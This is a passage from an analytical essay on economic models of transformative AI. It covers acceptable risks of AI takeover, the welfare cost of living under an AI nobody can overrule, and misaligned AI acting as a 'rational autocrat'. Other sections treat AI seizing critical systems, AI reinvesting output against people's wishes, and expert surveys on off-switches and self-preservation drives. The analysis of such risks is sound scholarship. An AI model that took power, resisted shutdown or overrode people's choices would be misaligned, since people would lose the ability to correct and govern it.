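Faster growth barely changes the acceptable risk of takeover when θ is 1.5. Growiec and Prettner try growth rates from 5% to 40% and discount rates from 0.2% to 5%, and the acceptable risk never exceeds about 0.3%. In their formula, even infinite growth would raise it only from 0.28% to 0.36% at a discount rate of 3%.

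C₀ matters most, but Growiec and Prettner describe it only as today's consumption relative to subsistence and do not state its value. Their results imply that it is about 47,000. At that level, people already have 99.5% of the satisfaction that consumption can ever bring, so a takeover can add almost nothing and is worth almost no risk.

A ratio of 47,000 is hard to defend. Jones puts American consumption at about $56,000 per person a year, which would make subsistence a little over one dollar a year. With a ratio of 50, subsistence would be about $1,100 a year, or $3 a day. Jones also puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries. A ratio for the whole world would be lower, because average consumption is far below the American level.

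The table applies Growiec and Prettner's formula to other ratios. Only the acceptable risks in the top row are their results; the rest are new calculations with the same growth and discount rates.

| Today's consumption, in multiples of subsistence | Value of a year of life if θ = 1.5, in years of consumption | Acceptable risk, θ = 1 | Acceptable risk, θ = 1.5 | Acceptable risk, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
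| 47,000 | 432 | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| 500 | 43 | 58% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 12 | 68% | 8.8% | 1.1% |
| 16 | 6 | 74% | 16% | 3.4% |

At 50 times subsistence, the planner with θ = 1.5 would accept a risk of 8.8%, about 31 times the published figure. The planner would then accept a 1% chance of immediate extinction, which reverses the recommendation.

The value of a year of life gives another way to check the ratio. With a ratio of 47,000 and θ at 1.5, a year of life is worth 432 years of consumption, or about $17 million at the consumption level in Jones's first paper. Jones estimates that it is worth six years of consumption. Matching that estimate would require a ratio of 16, and the acceptable risk would then be about 16%.

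The planner becomes much more cautious as θ rises whichever ratio one uses, so Growiec and Prettner's general point holds. But the claim that a takeover must be almost perfectly safe depends on a starting value at which people are already nearly as satisfied as they could be.

Their comparison also makes a takeover look better than it should. In their probability tree, transformative AI speeds up growth somewhat even if people stay in charge, but their welfare calculation assumes growth of only 1.75% a year without a takeover. If growth without a takeover were 5% a year, the acceptable risk at θ = 1.5 would fall from 0.28% to 0.17% with the published ratio, and from 8.8% to 5.5% with a ratio of 50.

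### Later extinction and the price of safety

Growiec and Prettner also consider a case where extinction is certain but delayed. With the same growth and discount rates, if θ is 1, the planner would accept a takeover as long as humanity had at least 42 more years. If θ is 1.5, the minimum rises to 196 years.

These results are closely related to the acceptable risks. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28% of the value of a future in which people are always close to full satisfaction. Losing that distant future for certain is therefore about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. With consumption at 50 times subsistence, the acceptable date would move from year 196 to about year 82.

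Discounting also explains why the planner is more tolerant of an AI that starts with good goals but cannot correct them. If such an AI would cause extinction after 50 years, the planner with θ at 1.5 would accept a 1.2% chance that the AI was of this kind, compared with 0.28% if extinction would be immediate. If the danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, as with mounting side effects, the planner would never accept a takeover unless the effect was too small to detect in Growiec and Prettner's calculation.

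They then assume that nobody can stop AI development and calculate how much the planner would pay to make it safe. These results use θ = 1. A higher value would make people willing to pay more.

| Danger that the payment removes | Share of consumption worth giving up every year |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance that an aligned AI causes extinction after 50 years | 93.9% |
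| 1% chance of immediate extinction, plus a 1% chance that an aligned AI causes extinction after 50 years | 25% |

Consumption in this world grows 30% a year, so people who permanently gave up 87.5% of it would start with an eighth of today's consumption and be back at today's level in about seven years. The sacrifice amounts to a seven-year delay in becoming enormously rich. It would be much harder to bear if growth turned out to be slow.

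Unlike Jones's spending estimates, these figures are the most the planner would pay if the money were certain to remove the danger completely. They don't show whether anyone could provide that certainty. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety and alignment. That conclusion holds without the extreme figures, since actual spending is close to zero as a share of world output and even Jones's more cautious calculation usually supports spending at least 1% of GDP.

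### The missing price of losing control

These numbers don't include any loss from living under an AI that nobody can overrule. Growiec and Prettner write that an aligned, corrigible AI brings faster growth "without incurring any additional costs or risks", so the planner always prefers it to human control.

Their welfare formula can still give the size of the missing cost that would change the decision. Suppose the AI is certain to be aligned, but having no say reduces everyone's welfare by a constant percentage. That loss cancels the benefit of a takeover when it equals the highest acceptable risk of extinction, because both reduce the value of the takeover by the same proportion. With Growiec and Prettner's numbers, the break-even loss is 45% if θ is 1 and 0.28% if θ is 1.5. Anyone who accepts 0.28% as the limit on extinction risk should therefore reject even a takeover by an AI that is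 certain to be aligned if having no say would reduce welfare by more than 0.28%.

A loss of 0.28% is equivalent to losing one day of life a year. It is also equivalent to losing about 61% of today's consumption, because extra consumption is worth so little to people who are already near the ceiling. If consumption is 50 times subsistence, the break-even loss is 8.8%, equivalent to losing 32 days of life a year or about 58% of consumption. Because the consumption equivalent changes far less than the time equivalent between these cases, a useful survey question would be whether people would give up more than half of what they consume to keep the power to overrule their rulers.

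The same reasoning applies to Jones's second model. When θ is 2, a safe AI that provided infinite consumption would not be worth having if its rule made life more than 7.1% worse. If it also doubled life expectancy, that threshold would rise to about 30%. In these models, longer life is therefore the strongest compensation for losing control, provided that people could not get it while staying in charge.

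Jones can estimate the value of life from what people pay to avoid danger. Neither he nor Growiec and Prettner have a comparable estimate for political control. People take risks for self-government in revolutions and wars of independence, but they usually also expect better treatment afterwards. A benevolent AI would already treat them well, so their willingness to fight bad governments does not directly show how much they would object to its rule.

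Treating domination as a deduction from welfare also has a deeper problem, because keeping control of the future may itself be one of humanity's goals. People try to shape their surroundings, and they often resent decisions made for them even when the decisions are good. If so, an AI that ruled them permanently would violate one of the goals it was supposed to serve, however generous it was. It could be fully aligned only by giving power back or declining to take it. The cornucopia branch of the probability tree would then be impossible unless people had stopped caring about self-government.

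A defender of the economists' approach could reply that most people already have almost no influence over national decisions, since one vote rarely changes an election, and still enjoy their lives. But voters can remove a government together, and a person may value living in a society with that power even if they don't expect their own vote to be decisive.

### Misaligned rulers who leave people alive

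The models also leave out domination by a misaligned AI that lets people survive. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) criticises Jones and others for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence will harm humans, without examining its incentives. An AI that wants only paperclips might still want the zinc that people produce. People would stop producing if the AI seized everything, but it could keep collecting if it took 40% of their output every year.

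Thompson calls such an AI a rational autocrat, borrowing the idea from theories of why dictators leave their subjects enough to keep working. A patient AI with no rivals would have an incentive to do the same, even if people could neither punish it nor escape. If the AI cared little about the future, people could threaten to produce only what they needed to survive, which might persuade it to pay for goods in advance. In Thompson's account, the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

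Like Salib and Goldstein's case for trade, this argument fails once people's land and energy are worth more to the AI than their work. Thompson's autocrat may therefore fit the early years of a takeover better than the long run.

Survival under a bad ruler changes the growth calculation. Suppose a misaligned AI leaves everybody alive but permanently cuts consumption to a tenth of today's level. With Growiec and Prettner's original numbers and θ at 1.5, the acceptable chance of misalignment rises from 0.28% to about 20%. People at 4,700 times subsistence would still be close to the ceiling on satisfaction, so the formula treats lasting poverty and subjection as a minor loss. Few people would consider it cautious to accept a 20% chance of tyranny, but a planner who used the formula might do so.

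A more recent paper, Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. It defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control, whether or not anyone dies. Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 75%, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements.

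In one alternative, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops stronger models at the original pace. By then its computing power has grown, so development takes a smaller share and the rest can stay on safety. The chance of losing control falls to 8%, even though safety research is less productive than in the full-speed case. Customers get nothing for two years and lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years.

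Gan reports the risk and the cost separately, but dividing the 13% cost by the 67-point reduction in risk gives a rough break-even point. The slower path is worthwhile for anyone who thinks permanently losing control would be worse than losing about a fifth of the value of five years of the company's services.

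## Economic models in which people stay in charge

Unlike the calculations about extinction, most economic forecasts of advanced AI don't allow for the chance that AI goes badly wrong, because economists usually want to know what AI will do to output, wages and jobs. These forecasts treat AI as a machine that people own. In four recent models of this kind, people stay in charge in every scenario, though the scenarios range from growth of about 2% a year in some to incomes that become infinite around 2060 in another.

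### Three paths to 2030

The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published one of these models in September 2026. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) traces three paths for the American economy to the start of 2030, called modest, substantial and extreme change, without assigning probabilities to them.

The model divides work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts. AI can help a worker with a task or do it alone. If AI does it alone, the task passes from labour to capital. The first five rows of the table list assumptions, and the rest list results.

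| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
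| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme case, AI does 30% of all work. Cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work) account for 62% of employment, so AI does almost half of cognitive work. This automation raises productivity by about 13%. GDP rises much more because higher returns attract investment, which makes the capital stock 56% larger than it would be without AI.

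Workers as a group gain almost nothing, because their share of income falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third. Nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would fully compensate cognitive workers. Wages depend on how quickly the economy can add machines. In the extreme case, the average wage falls 9% below its path without AI if capital responds slowly, but rises 30% above that path if investors can supply any amount of capital at the usual return.

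This model represents human control through ownership. The returns to capital, including AI, "accrue to capital's owners", and Korinek and colleagues say that they leave out catastrophic risks and political economy. Yet the model's cognitive jobs include some of the most powerful positions in the United States. The official occupational classification lists chief executives and legislators under management, and judges under legal occupations. If AI did half of that work, it might be making many important decisions, but the model would show only a shift of income from wages to capital. It has no variable for whether an owner or a voter could still overrule the AI.

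The model also cannot produce the sudden jump in capabilities that drives *AI 2027*. It assumes a fixed path for AI's abilities, so the extra research that better AI makes possible does not improve AI further. In the extreme case, this research adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, an effect that Korinek and colleagues call a likely lower bound.

### Tools and agents

RAND's model is about how much autonomy to give AI. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares a Tool World, where AI only makes people more productive, with an Agent World, where it can replace them. The production formulas differ by one term:

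Tool World: Y = K^α (A·L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α (A(L + ωN))^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, A is technology, L is the number of human workers and α is capital's share of income, set at 35%. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of people whose work one agent can do, from 1 to 10. The number of agents grows with the stock of computing hardware, whose price falls 15% a year. Agents in Agent World can also do research, which raises A, whereas AI in Tool World only assists human researchers. Sometime between 2026 and 2030, the agents in Agent World become able to copy themselves, and their numbers can then grow faster than the hardware.

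Nobody knows most of these values, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing each value from a wide range. Growth averages 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, compared with 1.8% without AI. On average, Agent World's GDP in 2045 is about 3.6 times Tool World's.

A few explosive runs account for much of that average. Median growth in Agent World is 4.6%, and after 20 years at that rate an economy would be about 65% larger than one growing at 2%. Tool World grows slightly faster in about 2% of runs, because the agents are few and not very productive. The largest gains, which account for most of Agent World's appeal, appear only when agents make up at least 90% of researchers.

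Sytsma is more explicit than the other modellers about assuming that people stay in control. Agent World assumes that developers have solved safety and alignment, an assumption Sytsma calls unproven. In a footnote, Sytsma adds that the model counts agents' output as a benefit to people, which could be wrong if agents had conflicting interests or if the returns from their work went mainly to AI systems.

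The report also estimates what people would give up by keeping AI as a tool. To make up for slower growth until 2045, Tool World would have to provide other benefits, such as safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP. If the gap in growth lasted beyond 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times. Sytsma considers the threshold fairly low, given that the benefits might include avoiding extinction or permanent disempowerment.

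The most cautious planner needs the least compensation because it gives less weight to the few runs in which Agent World becomes extremely rich. Fear of catastrophe is not the reason, since none of the 1,000 runs contains one.

Who governs also depends on more than whether AI systems are tools or agents. A government could lose effective control in Tool World if its officials always did what their tools recommended, and people could keep control in Agent World if they set the agents' goals and could dismiss them.

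### The transition to AGI

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity, which they think of as the amount of computing a machine needs to do them. The limit of what machines can do rises exponentially. Either a machine or a person can do tasks below the limit, but only a person can do tasks above it. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

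Wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. As long as there are plenty of machines for the tasks that machines can do, people work only on the rest, where they are scarce and well paid. If investment falls behind, there are too few machines for the newly automated tasks, so some people have to do the same tasks as machines, and all wages fall to what a machine would earn.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

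| Scenario | What machines can do | Growth and wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks become automatable each year, without end | Output grows about 2% a year, and wages rise with it |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse; growth reaches 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years; growth takes off sooner |
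| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all of them | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the model's numerical example, the wage falls from about 1.4 units to 0.5, a drop of nearly two-thirds. Nobody in the model suffers from this, because a single representative household does all the work and owns all the capital. It loses wages but receives the returns on machines. In a real economy, a worker without shares would lose the wages and get nothing in exchange.

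Assuming a single household also avoids the problem of control. No other household can dispute its property, so the model needs no courts or police to protect it. Machines do what the firm renting them directs, and the firm maximises profit.

Korinek and Suh consider how a society might limit AI's role by reserving some jobs for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, even when machines could do them. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", human labour would stay scarce and wages could keep rising. In the model, the benefit is higher pay, but keeping human judges and lawmakers would also preserve some of people's power to overrule AI, which might justify the policy even if it had no effect on wages.

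### Letting AI choose how much to invest

The 18% growth rate in this model looks like a fact about technology, but it depends on what the household wants. After full automation, growth is:

g = (A − ρ − δ)/θ = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2 = 0.18

A is the output that each unit of capital produces in a year, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. ρ is the household's impatience, and θ is its risk aversion, which Korinek and Suh write as η. Growth of 18% requires the household to reinvest 56% of output and consume the other 44%.

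The model would represent AI domination if an AI system, instead of the household, chose consumption. If s is the share of output that the AI reinvests, growth is sA − δ. The following table is a new calculation that uses Korinek and Suh's values and starts from an output of 100.

| Who decides | Share reinvested | Growth | People's consumption at first | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
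| The household | 56% | 18% | 44 | 266 | 1,610 |
| An AI that gives people what it does not reinvest | 90% | 35% | 10 | 331 | 10,966 |
| An AI that gives people nothing | 100% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Growth is fastest in the last row, where people get nothing, so ranking the three outcomes by GDP alone would put them in the wrong order.

In the middle row, people at first consume less than a quarter of what they would have chosen, but after about nine years they are better off than they would have been under their own rule. The household could have reinvested 90% itself and decided against it, so by its own preferences the later wealth is not worth the early years of low consumption. An AI that cared only about long-run output would impose those years anyway.

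This could happen even if people kept their property on paper. An AI that managed every company could reinvest all the profits and never pay a dividend, so shareholders would own a rapidly growing fortune they could not spend.

### Weak links

In the preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) expect much slower change unless AI breaks sharply with the past. They call bottlenecks "weak links" and use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, so one task is even harder to substitute for another than in the other models.

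They begin with a thought experiment. Suppose machines became infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed. Output would rise by a factor of:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so infinitely good software would raise output by less than 1%. If machines became infinitely good at all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were higher, the same improvement in cognitive work would raise output by half (at an elasticity of 0.5) or more than triple it (at 0.75).

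This result assumes that nothing else changes, so the people who used to do the cognitive work do nothing afterwards. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and were as good at them as the people already there, the same model would give a rise of nearly half. That assumption is too generous, since few lawyers can quickly retrain as electricians. The true figure for a lasting change probably lies between the two.

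Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on a model in which new ideas improve machines, firms automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Using American data, they estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In computer manufacturing, the gap was 9.5 points.

If the whole economy continues as in the past, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If it starts to behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, but that is roughly when the last weak links would disappear. Jones and Tonetti also consider a future in which 3% of tasks can never be automated. Growth then rises for a while but eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve at their work.

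Their historical estimates are less certain than these forecasts might suggest. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period, and they describe this measurement as heroic. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Other critics think the forecasts are too cautious. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a version of the paper in which growth reached 13% by 2040 in the fastest case. The post predicts growth of at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones allows for.

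Jones and Tonetti expect that for decades people will keep jobs such as caring for a patient with dementia, rewiring an old building and teaching kindergarten. In their model, if machines never learn the last 3% of tasks, labour's share of income eventually approaches 100%. AI could still be running every ministry and company in that economy, so high wages would not be evidence that people govern.

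Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing its dangers forward. An AI that was superhuman only at software could do little to raise GDP, but a criminal might use it to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. Likewise, an AI might need only a few abilities to seize control of important systems, so a takeover could happen long before AI could do every job.

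### What the four models take for granted

In three of the models, AI is a kind of capital. All output goes to workers as wages or to the owners of capital, so AI systems have no income or spending of their own. In Sytsma's model, AI agents are workers instead, but they have no households and receive no pay.

| Model | Who benefits from AI's work | Who decides how much to invest |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | Owners of capital | Investors, who supply more capital when returns rise |
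| Sytsma | The economy as a whole | Nobody; investment is a fixed share of output in each run |
| Korinek and Suh | One household | The household |
| Jones and Tonetti | Workers and owners of capital | Nobody; investment and research are fixed shares of output |

Each model also assumes that contracts hold. Firms pay their workers and investors, and no machine refuses an order or keeps what it produces.

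These simplifications are sensible for many purposes. In the modest scenario for 2030, for example, AI does 4% of all work, and leaving out a takeover hardly affects the unemployment forecast. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, however, machines can do everything people can, including managing firms, collecting taxes and enforcing property rights. The household's income then depends entirely on machines continuing to respect its ownership, and the model includes no reason for them to do so.

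For the same reason, these models cannot show whether explosive growth requires a takeover, as Growiec and Prettner claim. Korinek and Suh model an economy that grows 18% a year for the benefit of human owners, but they do not specify who makes the decisions inside its firms and government. AI may be making all of them, so the model is not a clear counterexample.

### An argument that people will keep control

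In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to expect humans to stay in control of AI. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but gradually, and remained tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. People today are far more powerful than people were 5,000 years ago, mostly because of better technology and institutions, not better brains. In their view, a highly intelligent AI would have little power if people gave it few permissions, and the people supervising it would have AI tools of their own. They also think extra intelligence is of limited use for some tasks. They predict that AI will not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events, where much depends on chance, or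 at persuading people to act against their own interests.

These models predict that AI adoption will take decades where mistakes could do serious harm. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. A hospital that wants AI to choose treatments has to test it, train staff and satisfy regulators, however clever the AI is. Slow adoption would give people time to notice problems.

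People would also have new work to do. When machines took over manual labour, many workers became machine operators, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of directing and monitoring AI. This does not require a person to approve every decision, because companies can audit AI systems, restrict their access, and install circuit breakers that stop them automatically. If these methods work, people can keep authority without becoming a bottleneck, like the owner of the shipping company.

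Markets and regulators may punish companies that lose control of their products. The robotaxi company Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service.

That example works because the harm was obvious and regulators could trace it to one company. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that a firm has much less reason to be careful when its mistakes take years to appear or mainly harm other people. Supervisory jobs also protect people only if the supervisors can understand what they are checking.

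Slow adoption is a weaker safeguard inside AI companies, which can use their own systems for research before hospitals or banks adopt them. Restricting access may not be enough there either, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures. This is a large omission for the question of domination, because armies have the physical force a takeover might need. An argument that hospitals will adopt AI slowly does not show that armies will.

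The *AI 2027* team replied in 2025 that people had adopted chatbots much faster than earlier technologies. But using a chatbot to draft a letter is different from letting it run a power station, so this rapid adoption is only weak evidence about the decisions that matter most.

The two groups published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it had fully general human-level abilities, but that an AI with those abilities would not be one if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think people have the time and the means to stay in control if they limit what they let AI do, but they do not regard this outcome as guaranteed.

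## What separates the two kinds of analysis, and what evidence bears on it

A growth model in which people stay in charge and a scenario that ends in a takeover can describe the same economy for years, so ordinary economic statistics are little help in telling which is right. Expert opinion, bond prices and the behaviour of today's AI systems are other possible evidence, but each could look much the same in both futures.

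### Abundance and extinction on one chart

In June 2025, Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put economic growth and human extinction on one chart. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* plots American GDP per person since 1870, which has grown about 1.9% a year, and extends the line to 2050 along four paths. One path follows the old trend. Another adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years, which makes people only a few thousand dollars a year richer by 2050. The other two follow a "singularity", in which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes rapid and unpredictable. In the benign version machines end scarcity, and in the other they turn malevolent and humanity dies out. Wynne and Derr call both extreme paths hypothetical and see little evidence for giving either much weight.

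*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, February 2026) presents five paths for world GDP per person. The slower ones come from the economist Daron Acemoglu and the bank Goldman Sachs, and the fastest comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who expects AI to improve itself very quickly.

| Path | Taken from | Growth in GDP per person |
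|---|---|---|
| Modest growth | Acemoglu | 2.19% a year |
| Widespread adoption | Goldman Sachs | 2.74% a year until 2035, then 2.07% |
| Baseline AGI | Korinek and Suh | Rises steadily from 2.07% to 18% a year by 2045 |
| Intelligence explosion | Aschenbrenner | 15% in 2027, then 30% a year |
| Human extinction | Yudkowsky and Soares | Same as baseline AGI until 2030, then a fall to zero in 2031 |

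On the extinction path, growth reaches roughly 6% in 2030, when the average person is a fifth to a quarter richer than in 2025. An economist with perfect data at the end of that year could not tell this path from the baseline AGI path. O'Neill and colleagues assumed this overlap, and they support the assumption by quoting Yudkowsky's prediction that growth would stay at 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

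Fast growth would still raise the probability of a takeover by making an AI boom of either kind more likely. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to ordinary growth, 10% to an AI boom that people control, and 10% to an AI boom that ends in a takeover. Growth then reaches 6%, which this person considers 20 times as likely in either boom as in an ordinary economy. The chance of ordinary growth drops to about 17%, and the chance of each boom rises to about 42%. The person now considers a takeover about four times as likely as before, but still considers the two booms equally likely.

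Neither chart has a line for a future in which AI dominates humanity but people survive. If a benevolent AI ruled permanently, GDP per person could follow the benign path forever. The fall to zero also depends on an accounting choice. The charts show zero because output is worth nothing to people who no longer exist. If automated factories kept running while people died, output per person would rise as the population shrank and become undefined once the population reached zero.

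Growiec and Prettner argue that explosive growth requires an AI takeover. Several years of growth at 20–30% would therefore be evidence that a takeover had happened, but only for someone who already accepts their theory.

### Three doctrines

O'Neill and colleagues think the growth forecasts differ so much largely because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence and most economists do not. They add that the lowest estimates consider only the abilities of models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. This difference in expectations explains much of the disagreement about growth but less of the disagreement about control. Korinek and Suh, for example, assume that machines will be able to do every task, yet the household in their model still owns everything.

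Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, separate the two disagreements. They work for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, and the AI company Conjecture. They sort experts into three doctrines:

- **Dominance.** The first country or company to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power over everyone else and can keep it.
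- **Extinction.** People lose control of superintelligence, and humanity dies out or loses its power permanently.
- **Replacement.** AI takes over some or nearly all human work, but states and markets survive, and people still take part in the economy, if only as owners and consumers.

Believers in dominance and in extinction largely agree that superintelligence may arrive within a few years and that it could overcome any human attempt to restrain it. They disagree about whether developers will learn to align it in time. Believers in replacement usually expect slower progress and less powerful machines. Most economic forecasts fit the replacement doctrine, including some in which all human labour becomes unnecessary.

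Amadori and colleagues' scheme has no place for someone who expects a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. They put permanent disempowerment under the extinction doctrine because they consider it about as grave as the doctrine's other outcomes. Someone who expects cornucopia in Growiec and Prettner's sense would agree with that doctrine that people will lose control, but disagree about what follows. Counting the supporters of each doctrine would therefore not show how many experts expect AI domination.

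### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts about some of the beliefs behind this split. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

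| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Future AIs will be tools with no goals of their own | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
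| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The statement about turning AI off comes closest to addressing AI domination, because it concerns whether people could take back control. About a third of the experts agreed with it. Safety researchers rejected it almost unanimously, but their averages appear to come from only seven people, since each average is a whole number of sevenths.

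Field finds two camps in the answers. One sees AI as a controllable tool. Its members expect AI to have no goals of its own, trust that it can be switched off and want AGI soon. The other sees AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a species than a piece of software. The camps are loose, because Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that threshold, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many respondents must hold some beliefs from each camp.

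Field suspects that sceptics have not read the arguments. About 63% of respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation and resources. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% trusted the off switch, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, which would produce the same pattern. Field also gave respondents five-minute passages to read, some of them arguing that AI is dangerous, and their opinions barely changed. That counts somewhat against the idea that ignorance explains the disagreement, although such short passages are a weak test.

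### Asking about loss of control

Few surveys ask about loss of control separately from extinction. The best-known attempt is a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which randomly varied the wording of its main question. Some respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 5%. Others gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%.

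These answers are inconsistent. Any disaster that happens because people cannot control AI is also a disaster that AI advances cause, so the narrower outcome cannot be more probable than the broader one. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The wording also affects the headline figure. O'Neill and colleagues report that 38% of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, but about half of those asked about losing control did. Neither version of the question separates people who expected death from people who expected survival without power, and both would count life under a benevolent AI only if the respondent considered it a severe loss.

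Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, is one forecaster who did separate them. Amadori and colleagues list his estimate of the risk of extinction from losing control of superintelligence as 50%. But in his own 2023 breakdown, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%. His figure nearest to 50% was 46%, for humanity irreversibly damaging its future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI. On these numbers, a takeover would have an even chance of leaving most people alive, and more than half the risk of lasting damage comes from scenarios without a takeover.

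Opinions on timing have changed a lot since 2023, and opinions on control may have changed with them. O'Neill and colleagues note that in 2020 the median forecast on the site Metaculus put the first general AI system in 2062, and that by April 2026 the median had moved to 2032.

Economists have mostly forecast output and wages rather than estimating the probability of humans losing control of AI. Wynne and Derr put no number on either singularity, and Jones's risk figures are only illustrations. Some economists have tried to infer investors' beliefs from their financial decisions.

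### Interest rates as a test

People who expect to be much richer in 30 years have little reason to save, because they need the money more now. People who expect to be dead have little reason to save either. If many investors held either belief, borrowers would have to offer high interest rates to attract savings. A standard approximation, which leaves out uncertainty, is:

r = ρ + m + θg

Here r is the real interest rate (after inflation), ρ is people's ordinary impatience, m is the yearly risk of extinction, g is expected growth in consumption, and θ is risk aversion. The table is a new calculation with ρ at 1% and θ at 1.

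| What investors expect | Growth in consumption | Yearly risk of extinction | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary economy | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Abundance | 10% | 0% | 11% |
| Doom | 2% | 8% | 11% |
| AI rule that freezes people's consumption but honours their bonds | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Abundance and doom produce the same rate, so a rise to 11% would show that investors took transformative AI seriously, but not whether they expected abundance or doom. In the last row, AI domination lowers the rate, because people who will never be richer have more reason to save.

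Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) applied this reasoning to government bonds in *AGI and the EMH* (the efficient market hypothesis, the view that prices reflect what investors collectively know). Because real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong about it.

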